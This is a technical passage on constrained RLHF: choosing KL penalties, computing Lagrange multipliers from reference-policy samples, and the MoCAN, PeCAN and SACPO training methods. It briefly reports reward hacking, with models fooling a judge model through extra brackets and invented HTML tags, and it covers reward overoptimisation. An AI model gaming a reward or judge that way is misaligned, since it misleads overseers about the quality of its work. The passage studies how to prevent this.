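The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats (units of divergence measured with natural logarithms). The improvement grows only as the square root of the divergence, so in the simplest form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the improvement by about 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting of samples, so the law still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

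Utility models have the same weakness as reward models. A margin of 2 in learned harmlessness guarantees a higher score, but people may see a smaller improvement or none. A constraint has one advantage here, since it stops pushing a score up once the threshold is met.

### Thresholds where a score stops tracking quality

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used this property to prevent overoptimisation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. The METEOR score compared the wording of each line with the human original, and another score measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a proxy for true quality.

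The researchers first maximised each score alone with no KL penalty. In both cases quality rose and then fell, and they call the score at which quality peaked the *proxy point*. Because the scores are correlated, they also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, which peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

They then minimized the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, with the proxy points as thresholds for the scores. In one version each score had to be at least its proxy point, and in another it had to equal it. Under the equality constraint the multiplier can turn negative, which pushes a score back down if it overshoots.

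Both versions produced better conversations than PPO with fixed weights, even though PPO used the best weights from ten trial runs. The equality version did slightly better than the other, perhaps because the intent score drifted above its proxy point in the other version. The equality version also held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long. Another design maximised the weighted sum with the proxy points as ceilings but did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

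Setting the thresholds 10% lower gave faster early progress but lower final quality, and setting them 10% higher also reduced quality. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those found one score at a time. To avoid the preliminary runs, the researchers also used the Nelder–Mead search method to adjust the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. The results were good, although the search sometimes settled on a local peak, and the range of workable thresholds was small enough that the search may have started near a good pair.

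The experiment used a small model and two scores, with no human judges. Every version also needed some access to true quality, because the proxy score alone does not show where it fails. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single reward model built on a language model. The paper located the proxy point in several runs and used the most conservative value.

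A proxy point is the score beyond which a utility model can no longer be trusted. If the safety threshold, the level of harmlessness someone requires, lies beyond the harmlessness model's proxy point, changing the multipliers will not help, and the designer needs a better utility model.

### The price of a margin

Every positive margin forces some departure from the reference policy, and Pinsker's inequality gives the minimum. It states that the probability of any event differs between two distributions p and q by at most √(KL(p‖q)/2). The average of a utility between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than the largest such difference in probability. An improvement of b on one prompt is therefore at most √(KL/2). The same bound holds for averages over prompts, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average. Squaring both sides gives

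KL(π, π_ref) ≥ 2b².

A margin of 0.25 requires a divergence of at least 0.125 nats, and a margin of 0.5 requires at least 0.5 nats. The penalty in units of reward is β times the divergence, so when β is 0.1, the penalty for the smaller margin is at least 0.0125 points.

The true minimum divergence can be much higher than the bound. For a yes-or-no property with the same frequency on every prompt, the minimum is the divergence between two coin flips, one with the old frequency and one with the new. Raising the frequency from 50% to 75% takes 0.131 nats, close to the bound, but the same 25-point increase from 5% to 30% takes 0.324. The minimum also rises when only some prompts leave room for improvement. If only one in ten does, an overall margin of 0.025 requires a margin of 0.25 on those prompts. The average divergence must then be at least 0.0125, ten times the bound for a margin of 0.025.

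Many utility models produce unbounded scores. If the scores are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, the argument Aouad and colleagues use gives KL ≥ b²/(2σ²) for a margin of b. If σ is 4 on every prompt, a margin of 4 needs at least half a nat and a margin of 8 needs at least 2 nats.

### Objections to the reference policy

A policy can be safer than an unsafe reference and still be unsafe, which is a reason to use a safer model or an absolute level as the baseline instead. Training can still keep the policy close to the unsafe model if that model gives safe responses often enough. The Alpaca-7B reproduction was harmless on about 47% of Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts. If that rate were the same for every prompt, reweighting its responses could raise it to 95% with a KL divergence of 0.55 nats from the reference. A model that was harmless one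 time in a thousand would need 6.4 nats to reach the same rate, and at that distance the learned reward and cost scores might no longer be reliable. An average can also improve while the worst responses get worse, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's.

Another complaint is that a fixed reference policy limits improvement. In the ideal problem, a smaller KL penalty weight β removes most of this limit, but training may then fail for a different reason. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. On this problem, REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, raises the average reward while driving the probability of the best response almost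 to zero. Getting within ε of the best reward can then take a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A weak KL penalty does not prevent this, and a strong one keeps the policy from reaching the best reward.

Their solution is to reset the anchor repeatedly to the latest policy, so each round can use a strong penalty and the small improvements add up. If every round finds its exact optimum, t rounds with a penalty of β give the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/t. For a starting model like the one above and a β of 1, getting within 0.01 of the best reward takes 249 rounds by their formula. The guarantee for practical algorithms covers a simplified class of models with fixed features and trainable weights on top.

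Developers of reasoning models often leave out the KL term. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero, arguing that the penalty discourages a model from exploring new ways of reasoning, and cites DAPO, a 2025 training recipe. In contrast, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that DAPO's techniques slowed the loss of variety in responses, but that a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy. It resets the reference policy periodically, as does ProRL, a related method for long training runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that without resets, the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective, and training stalls after a few hundred steps.

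When answers can be checked, the penalty often makes little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and reported an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. But *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, without a penalty, GRPO collapsed when training small models from scratch with rewards only at the end of a task. That penalty kept the model close to the recent policy that had generated the training data, so it served to steady the updates rather than preserve an earlier model.

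The most useful comparison for constrained training is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other replaced the correctness rule with a language model's judgement. The paper also tested a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which favours solutions where small changes in the model barely affect the reward. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

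| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge model, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, dropping the KL penalty did no harm. With the judge model, training without the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models had learned to fool the judge, for instance with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Constrained RLHF usually depends on learned reward and utility models, so the results with the judge model are more relevant to it. The gradient penalty did best in all four cases, which suggests that anchoring to a reference policy is not the only way to prevent reward hacking. But the gradient penalty doesn't supply a base distribution,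 so the formula for the best policy no longer applies.

Resetting the anchor had mixed results in the same study. On a summarisation task, it raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β gave as high a rate. For another model, the rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. In a constrained problem, the baseline should stay at the original model when the anchor moves, because otherwise every reset will require the full margin again.

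*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the reference model but replaces the usual KL penalty with one that compares only the correct responses of the two policies. Training can then move the policy away from the reference model's mistakes without incurring a penalty. A version for harmlessness would need a reliable way to mark each response as safe or unsafe.

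Some preference methods, such as SimPO, have no reference model. Where DPO compares the model being trained with the reference, SimPO uses the model's average log-probability per token. This saves memory, but multipliers computed from a reference policy's samples no longer predict the trained model's average utilities. Margins still make sense, because we can sample responses from two models and compare their scores.

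### Choosing β

The multipliers depend on β. Take a prompt with two responses, an answer with a reward of 1 and a harmlessness of 0, and a refusal with a reward of 0 and a harmlessness of 1. The reference policy gives each half the time. A margin of 0.25 requires the trained policy to refuse 75% of the time, and the multiplier that achieves this is

λ = 1 + β ln 3.

The 1 offsets the reward for answering, and β ln 3 offsets the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The multiplier is 1.11 when β is 0.1 and 2.10 when β is 1. If the multiplier is computed for a β of 0.1 but the policy is trained with a β of 1, the policy refuses only 53% of the time and misses most of the margin. The opposite mistake produces a policy that almost always refuses. Any change to β therefore requires new multipliers. Huang and colleagues point out that the same scored samples can be reused for many values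 of β and many margins, so new multipliers take little computation.

Raising β cannot reduce the divergence below the minimum needed to meet the margins. As β grows, the best policy approaches the policy that meets every margin while staying closest to the reference policy. Moskovitz and colleagues sought that policy directly. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy to gain reward, which raises the risk that it exploits errors in the scores.

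A value of β from another project is a poor guide because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling the reward has the same effect on an unconstrained policy as halving β. The coefficient can vary even within one paper. *Target Policy Optimization* uses 0.04 for its small GRPO runs and 0.001 for school mathematics.

A practical approach is to try several values of β, recomputing the multipliers and training a model for each. People, or a judge model not used in training, then compare the models. The best β is the one that gives the highest judged quality among the models that meet the margins. Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on the divergence and let β rise when the policy exceeds it and fall otherwise. Moskovitz and colleagues used this scheme for their ordinary PPO runs. The limit must be at least the smallest divergence at which the policy can meet the margins,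 and it should stay below the divergence at which judged quality starts to fall. If no limit satisfies both conditions, the designer has to lower the margins or improve the learned scores.

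## Finding the multipliers from the reference policy's own responses

Once an engineer has chosen the reward, the utilities, the margins and β, the solution depends on only m unknown numbers, one multiplier for each constraint. Huang and colleagues compute the multipliers before any training, using scored responses from the reference policy to a set of prompts.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

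A multiplier λ_j ≥ 0 adds λ_j points to the objective for each point by which the policy exceeds the jth threshold, and subtracts the same amount for each point of shortfall. The result is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) + Σ_j λ_j E_π[h_j],

where h_j = g_j − E_ref[g_j] − b_j as before. The average E_π[h_j] is the slack of the constraint, which is negative when the policy misses the threshold.

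For a policy that meets every constraint, L is smallest when all the multipliers are zero, which leaves the original objective. For a policy that misses a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier without limit drives L to minus infinity. The constrained problem is therefore equivalent to finding the policy with the highest L when the multipliers are chosen to minimize L for each policy.

The problem becomes easier when the multipliers are chosen before the policy. The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of L over all policies with the multipliers fixed at λ. For a policy that meets the constraints, the terms that L adds to the objective are never negative, so D(λ) is at least as high as that policy's objective. Every D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best objective attainable under the constraints, and the smallest D(λ) is the tightest bound.

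Strong duality means the tightest bound is exact. Mixing two policies averages their slacks and gives at least the average of their penalised objectives, so the attainable combinations of slack and objective form a convex region. A flat surface can therefore rest on the region at the point of zero slack, and its slopes are the multipliers. Strict feasibility keeps the surface from being vertical, which would make the multipliers infinite.

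### The best policy for fixed multipliers

With λ fixed, each prompt is a separate problem. Write s(x,y) = r(x,y) + Σ_j λ_j h_j(x,y) for the combined score, or r + λ·h for short. The policy must maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) [s(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

while its probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative s − β ln(π/π_ref) − β has the same value for every response. Hence ln(π/π_ref) equals s/β plus a constant, and

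π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x,y)/β) / Z_λ(x), with Z_λ(x) = E_{y∼π_ref} exp(s(x,y)/β).

Solving this equation for s and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[s] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The last term is the shortfall described earlier, which vanishes at π_λ, so the highest value is β ln Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts gives the dual function in closed form:

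D(λ) = β E_x ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r(x,y) + λ·h(x,y))/β).

We now search over m numbers instead of all policies, and the formula contains only the reference policy's responses and their scores. The thresholds inside h add the same constant to every response's score, so they cancel in π_λ, and training can use r + λ·g as its reward. They remain in D, where they determine the multipliers.

### Slope, curvature and uniqueness

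Differentiating D with respect to one multiplier gives the slack of the corresponding constraint under π_λ:

∂D/∂λ_j = E_{π_λ}[h_j].

If π_λ misses the jth threshold, D slopes downwards and a larger λ_j reduces it. The second derivatives are

∂²D/∂λ_i∂λ_j = (1/β) E_x Cov_{π_λ}(g_i, g_j),

the covariance of two utilities across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so D is convex and any local minimum is global. With a single constraint, raising the multiplier can never lower the average utility. With several, raising λ₁ also changes the average of any utility correlated with g₁, so the multipliers have to be found together.

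D is flat along a direction only if the corresponding weighted sum of utilities never varies between responses to the same prompt. The redundancy condition described earlier rules out such directions, so the multipliers are unique.

Latham and Moharrami also bound the size of the multipliers. Take any policy π̃ that exceeds each threshold j by ρ_j > 0, and let J(π̃) be its average reward minus its KL penalty. Then

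D(0) ≥ D(λ*) ≥ L(π̃, λ*) = J(π̃) + Σ_j ρ_j λ*_j,

so Σ_j ρ_j λ*_j is at most D(0) − J(π̃). This gives the search an upper limit. It also shows how the multipliers can explode when the margins approach the limit of what is attainable, because every available ρ_j then shrinks towards zero.

### Multipliers as prices

If a multiplier is positive at the minimum of D, the slope with respect to it is zero, so the policy meets that threshold exactly. If the multiplier is zero, the slope is zero or positive, so the policy meets or exceeds the threshold. In both cases the product of multiplier and slack is zero, which is called complementary slackness.

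In D, the margin b_j appears only in the term −λ_j b_j, so raising it by a small amount δ lowers the best attainable objective by about λ_j δ. The multiplier is therefore measured in points of reward per point of utility. Doubling the scale of a utility model and its margin halves the multiplier, so a larger multiplier on harmlessness than on humour does not show that harmlessness is harder to achieve.

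### A worked example

The earlier example with four equally likely responses can now be solved. Let β be 1 and let the reward be r = −g₁ + 2g₂, so a truthful response earns 2 points and a harmless one loses 1. Both margins are again 0.25, so each property must average 0.75. The two properties are independent under the reference policy, so the dual function splits into two parts:

D(λ) = ln[(1 + e^(λ₁−1))/2] − 0.75λ₁ + ln[(1 + e^(2+λ₂))/2] − 0.75λ₂.

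With both multipliers at zero, the policy follows the reward alone. Its harmlessness is 0.269, its truthfulness is 0.881 and its objective is 1.054. The slopes of D are −0.481 for λ₁ and +0.131 for λ₂, so λ₁ must rise while λ₂ stays at zero. The slope for λ₁ is σ(λ₁ − 1) − 0.75, which reaches zero at

λ₁ = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.099.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Reward alone | With both margins |
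|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and truthful | 1 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.661 |
| Harmless only | −1 | 0.250 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Truthful only | 2 | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.220 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.250 | 0.087 | 0.030 |

The new policy has a harmlessness of 0.75 and an unchanged truthfulness of 0.881. Its average reward is 1.012 and its divergence is 0.459, which gives an objective of 0.553. D(2.099, 0) is also 0.553. No policy that meets the margins can have an objective above any value of D, so this policy is the best of those that meet them.

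Raising the harmlessness margin from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers the objective by 0.0213, close to the predicted 0.0210. The truthfulness margin does not lower the objective until it passes 0.381, the improvement that optimizing the reward produces anyway.

The example also shows why multipliers must not go below zero. Without that rule, D would reach its minimum at λ₂ = −0.901, and the truthfulness constraint would act as an equality. Truthfulness would fall to exactly 0.75, and the objective would drop to 0.488. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier method, constrained DPO, leaves the rule out of its multiplier update.

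### Margins near or beyond the limit

If we delete the response that is both harmless and truthful, as in the earlier infeasible variant, and keep both margins at 0.25, the required averages add up to 7/6 and the attainable ones to at most 1. The two slopes of D therefore always add up to −1/6 or less. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises the sum of the multipliers by at least 1/6 at every step, so the sum exceeds 166 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing, while D falls without limit.

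With margins of exactly 1/6, the multipliers also grow forever, but D levels off at 0.095, the objective of the only policy that meets the margins. A steadily falling D therefore indicates that no policy can meet the margins, while a D that levels off as the multipliers keep growing indicates that the margins are at the limit of what a policy can meet.

Real scores show the same pattern. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lowered the limit on average cost for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing from 20 responses the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

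| Cost ceiling | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

The step from −4.25 to −4.50 raised the multiplier on harm tenfold but lowered the average cost by only 0.14. A jump this large is a reason to relax the margin or look for a better reference policy. The limit comes partly from the sample, however, because only the 20 sampled responses can be selected.

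### The calculation in practice

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw K responses from the reference policy to each of N prompts.
2. Score every response once with the reward model and all the utility models, and average each utility to estimate E_ref[g_j].
3. For the current multipliers, give each response to a prompt a weight proportional to exp((r + λ·g)/β), scaled so that the K weights sum to 1.
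4. Average each utility with these weights, then over prompts, and subtract E_ref[g_j] + b_j. The result is the estimated slack.
5. Replace each λ_j with max(0, λ_j − step × slack), and return to step 3 until the conditions of complementary slackness hold.

The reference probabilities do not appear in step 3 because the sampling already accounts for them, but this is true only if the sampling settings match the policy used as the KL anchor. Huang and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9 for generation. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, so it draws from a slightly truncated version of the model. In code, subtracting each prompt's highest combined score before taking exponentials prevents overflow without changing the weights.

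Steps 3 to 5 are projected gradient descent. For a single constraint, Latham and Moharrami show that the curvature of D is at most the average squared range of the utility, divided by 4β, and the inverse of this bound is a safe step size. In the worked example, the bound is 1/4 for each multiplier, and a step size of 4 moves λ₁ from 0 to 1.92, then 2.06, then 2.09.

Step sizes do not carry over between projects. Huang and colleagues predicted a safety improvement of 0.09 for a multiplier of 0.35 and 1.20 for a multiplier of 0.50, which implies a curvature of about 7.4. Gradient descent is stable at that curvature only for steps below 0.27. They report a constant step of 1, so their code probably scales the gradient differently.

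With a single constraint, the slack never falls as λ rises, so binary search can find λ without a step size. Starting from the interval [0, 10], twenty halvings leave an interval about 0.00001 wide. Latham and Moharrami use the upper end of the final interval, where the estimated slack is not negative. In their cautious version, they also raise the threshold by the possible error in the learned utility.

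An engineer can reuse the scores for another margin by changing only the constant in step 4. With one constraint, the engineer can compute the predicted improvement over a grid of multipliers and use the results to find the multiplier for any margin. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, multipliers of 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 2.00 gave predicted improvements of −1.42, 1.20, 3.47 and 5.39.

For the version without separate score models, Huang and colleagues train one DPO model on the helpfulness comparisons and one model π_j on the comparisons for each property j, all with the same β. They then replace h_j with

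β ln[π_j(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β KL(π_ref, π_j) − b_j.

In their tests, these implied scores predicted people's choices with less well calibrated probabilities than separate score models did.

### How many responses are enough

Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. When they varied these numbers, the multipliers stabilized with about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multipliers were too high, especially for strict margins. Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of responses deserves more attention than the number of prompts.

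An example shows where this error comes from. Suppose the reference policy shows a desired behaviour in 5% of its responses to every prompt, the reward does not depend on the behaviour, β is 1, and the margin requires a rate of 30%. The correct multiplier is 2.10. With only 10 responses per prompt, 60% of the prompts have no example of the behaviour, and reweighting the responses cannot add one. The other prompts have to make up the difference, so the calculation gives a multiplier of 3.13, even with unlimited prompts. A policy with that multiplier would show the behaviour in 55% of its responses. With 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier is 2.15 and the rate is 31%.

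Sampling too few responses pulls every estimate towards the reference policy's average. For a positive margin, this error makes the policy safer and less rewarding than necessary. For a negative margin that still restricts the policy, it can make the multiplier too low, so the policy misses its threshold.

The problem grows as β shrinks, because the weights depend on score differences divided by β. Huang and colleagues train with a β of 0.1 and list no separate value for the multiplier calculation. Their formula uses the raw scores, and the utility scores run from about −20 to 20. If the calculation also used a β of 0.1, a one-point lead in the combined score multiplied a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The average for a prompt then depended mainly on the best one or two of its 128 responses. The best score in a sample rises only slowly as the sample grows, so a multiplier that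 looks stable between 100 and 200 responses may still be drifting. The models they trained with these multipliers came close to the predicted improvements, which suggests that the remaining error was small for them.

Reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another is called importance sampling. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions, with a sharp cut-off on a logarithmic scale. By this rule, 20 responses per prompt suffice for a policy about 3.0 nats from the reference, 64 for 4.2 nats and 128 for 4.9. The divergence on each prompt matters because the policy can have to move much further on a few prompts than it does on average.

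The rule identifies samples that are far too small, but does not show that a sample is large enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact bounds. With exp(KL + t) samples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term that depends on how widely the log of the probability ratio varies. Reducing the first term alone to 10% takes 10,000 × exp(KL) samples. The guarantee in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* is looser still. Its bound on the error from sampling responses shrinks as 1/√K but includes the factor exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C bound the reward and cost and Λ is the largest multiplier considered. If R, C and Λ are all 1, this factor is about 3,000 when β is 1 and more than 10³⁴ when β is 0.1.

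In practice, researchers use far smaller samples. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with margins from 1 to 10 and judged 600 prompts with 64 responses each to be reasonable. On three GPUs, generating those responses took about 30 minutes and scoring them took about 20. The Lagrangian Reward Augmentation experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To guard against calibration prompts that differ from those seen in use, the researchers recalculated the multiplier on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This makes the result more cautious but does not remove the error from having only 20 responses per prompt.

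The engineer can run two checks without drawing new samples. Repeating the calculation with half the responses to each prompt shows whether the multipliers still depend on K. Computing 1/Σ_i w_i², where w_i are the weights from step 3, shows how many responses effectively contribute to a prompt's average. If this number is close to 1 on many prompts, the engineer should draw more responses to those prompts, raise β or lower the margins. A high number is less conclusive, because the weights can also be evenly spread when the sample contains no good response.

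Errors in the multipliers matter only through their effect on the utilities. Huang and colleagues' predicted improvement rises by 1.11 as the multiplier increases from 0.35 to 0.50, but by only 0.85 as it increases from 1.25 to 2.00. An error of 0.1 in the multiplier therefore shifts the predicted improvement by about 0.7 in the first range and 0.1 in the second. These predictions hold for the ideal policy π_λ, and a network that cannot represent that policy may need different multipliers.

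## Training once, or not at all, with fixed multipliers

With fixed multipliers, the constrained problem becomes ordinary alignment to a single score, r + λ·g. PPO could maximise this score, but Huang and colleagues use DPO because reinforcement learning is less stable and more sensitive to its settings. Their method has two versions. MoCAN needs a reward model and utility models, while PeCAN needs only preference data.

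### Labelling pairs with the combined score

MoCAN turns the combined score into artificial preference data. For each prompt, it scores two responses, either sampled from the reference policy or taken as a pair from an existing dataset. It then labels y₁ as preferred to y₀ with probability p = σ(s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₀)), where s is the combined score, and otherwise labels y₀ as preferred. Finally, it trains the policy on these labels with DPO, using the same β and reference policy used to compute the multipliers.

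Random labels may look wasteful when the scores already show which response is better, but without them the KL penalty would lose its force. Let Δ be the lead that the policy in training gives y₁ over y₀ in DPO's implied reward, β ln(π/π_ref). The average loss on the pair is

−p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ),

which is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, so that Δ equals the difference in combined scores. If this holds for every pair, ln(π/π_ref) equals s/β plus a constant for each prompt, and the policy is π_λ. If the higher-scoring response always won, p would be 1 and the loss would keep falling as Δ grew. Training could then push the policy much further from the reference than β allows.

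Large score differences bring back some of this problem. When one response leads by 5 points, the weaker one wins only 0.7% of the draws, so a small dataset may contain no draws that it wins. Using p directly in the loss, instead of drawing a label, avoids this sampling noise.

### Predicted and measured improvements

Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on the Alpaca-7B reproduction with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs with separate human rankings for helpfulness and safety. They took scores from the Beaver reward and cost models, which came from the first round of Safe RLHF. For each of eight safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4, they computed a multiplier and trained a model with β at 0.1. They then scored two responses from each model to every test prompt.

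| Multiplier | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval. The models with multipliers of 0.50 and 0.90 were slightly safer than predicted. For the three strictest margins, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so those models may have narrowly missed their thresholds. The intervals come from resampling the test results, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ.

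The same cost model helped set the multipliers, label the training pairs and measure the outcome. The close match therefore shows that DPO can reach roughly the policy the multipliers define, but not that people would find its answers safer.

GPT-4 Turbo provided a more independent check by comparing each model's responses with the reference policy's. It judged safety on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and helpfulness on ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues also tested the first-round Safe RLHF model, a DPO model trained only for helpfulness and DPO models trained only for safety. The MoCAN models were the safest at a given level of helpfulness. A larger multiplier made them safer and less helpful, as the theory predicts. But win rates can't confirm that a model met its safety margin, because the margin is in the cost model's units.

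Each model took about 15 hours to train on one 48-gigabyte GPU, using a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours, based on another project's running time and the size of the dataset.

All these experiments used a single constraint. The theory allows any number, but the researchers lacked a suitable dataset with several safety properties. Their results therefore don't show how well the predictions hold when two utilities are correlated and an error in one multiplier also shifts the other utility.

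### Reading scores from DPO models

In place of score models, PeCAN uses the DPO models described earlier, π_r for helpfulness and π_j for each property j. If π_j is the best policy for the utility g_j with a penalty of β, then

g_j(x,y) = β ln[π_j(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z_j(x),

where Z_j(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can compute the first term from two models' probabilities, but the second depends only on the prompt, so the comparisons contain no information about it.

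In a margin constraint the unknown term appears twice, with opposite signs. Both policies answer the same prompts, so

E_π[g_j] − E_ref[g_j]
= β E_π ln(π_j/π_ref) + β E_x ln Z_j(x) − β E_ref ln(π_j/π_ref) − β E_x ln Z_j(x)
= β E_π ln(π_j/π_ref) + β KL(π_ref, π_j).

The last step uses the definition of KL divergence, −E_ref ln(π_j/π_ref) = KL(π_ref, π_j). An absolute threshold t would instead require

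β E_π ln(π_j/π_ref) + β E_x ln Z_j(x) ≥ t,

and nothing cancels the unknown average. PeCAN therefore works only with margins, unless some other data fixes the zero of the scale.

The constants must also drop out of the dual function, which treats each prompt separately. In it, h_j contains β ln Z_j(x) minus its average over prompts. This difference is the same for every response to a prompt, so it comes out of the exponential as an added term, and these terms average to zero over prompts. The reward's constant adds β E_x ln Z_r(x) to the dual function, which does not change which λ minimizes it because the added term does not depend on λ.

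In a simple example, one prompt has two possible responses, an answer and a refusal, each with a reference probability of one half, and β is 1. If DPO on the harmlessness comparisons gives a model that refuses 90% of the time, its log-ratio to the reference policy is 0.588 for the refusal and −1.609 for the answer, and KL(π_ref, π_j) is 0.511. Adding 0.511 to both log-ratios gives 1.099 and −1.099, which average to zero under the reference policy. A policy that refuses 75% of the time therefore improves harmlessness by 0.75 × 1.099 − 0.25 × 1.099 = 0.55. The result is the same whether the true scores for the refusal and the answer are 2.2 and 0 or 12.2 and 10.

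After finding the multipliers, PeCAN labels the original pairs with the score

β ln(π_r/π_ref) + Σ_j λ_j β ln(π_j/π_ref)

and trains a final model on them with DPO. The total is m + 2 language models, or three for one constraint. An engineer can reuse published DPO models if they share the reference policy and their β is known, by multiplying each log-ratio by its own β.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poorer calibration of the scores implied by the first set of DPO models. Calibration errors also distort the margin. If every log-ratio is twice as large as it should be, an apparent improvement of 2 is an actual improvement of 1. The researchers did not check whether PeCAN met its margins, because PeCAN has no utility model to measure them with.

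Some of PeCAN's sample responses also contain broken sentences, such as one that begins "I don against advise". The model that produced them had a β of 0.025 and a multiplier of 3.2, so safety had a very strong influence relative to the KL penalty.

### One property at a time

Two successive DPO runs can also reach the constrained policy, without any combined labels. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, call this method SACPO. With one constraint, the formula for the best policy splits into factors:

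π_λ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(λg/β).

After rescaling, the first two factors give π_r, the best policy for the reward alone. The last factor reweights π_r by the utility, as an ordinary alignment run does with π_r as its reference policy and β/λ as its KL penalty. SACPO therefore runs DPO on the helpfulness data with π_ref and β, and then on the safety data with π_r and β/λ.

In theory, the order of alignment does not matter because the factors can be multiplied in any order. In the earlier example of an answer and a refusal, β is 1, answering has a reward of 1, and refusing has a harmlessness of 1. A margin of 0.25 requires a multiplier of 2.10. Aligning for reward first lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 27%, and aligning for harmlessness then raises it to 75%. In the opposite order, the rate rises to 89% and then falls to 75%.

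The second run must use the first run's model as the reference in its DPO loss. If the engineer starts from that model but keeps π_ref as the reference, training pushes the refusal rate toward 89%, which is the optimum for harmlessness without any reward.

The argument extends to several constraints, with one safety run for each constraint and a penalty of β/λ_j in the j-th run. But it depends on the KL penalty, because other divergences do not lead to exponentials that multiply in this way. Computing the multipliers first and training afterwards does extend to many other divergences.

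Because the runs are separate, the helpfulness and safety datasets need not share any prompts, and one run can use DPO while another uses KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which needs only a good-or-bad label on each response. The engineer can also start from a model that someone else has trained to be helpful.

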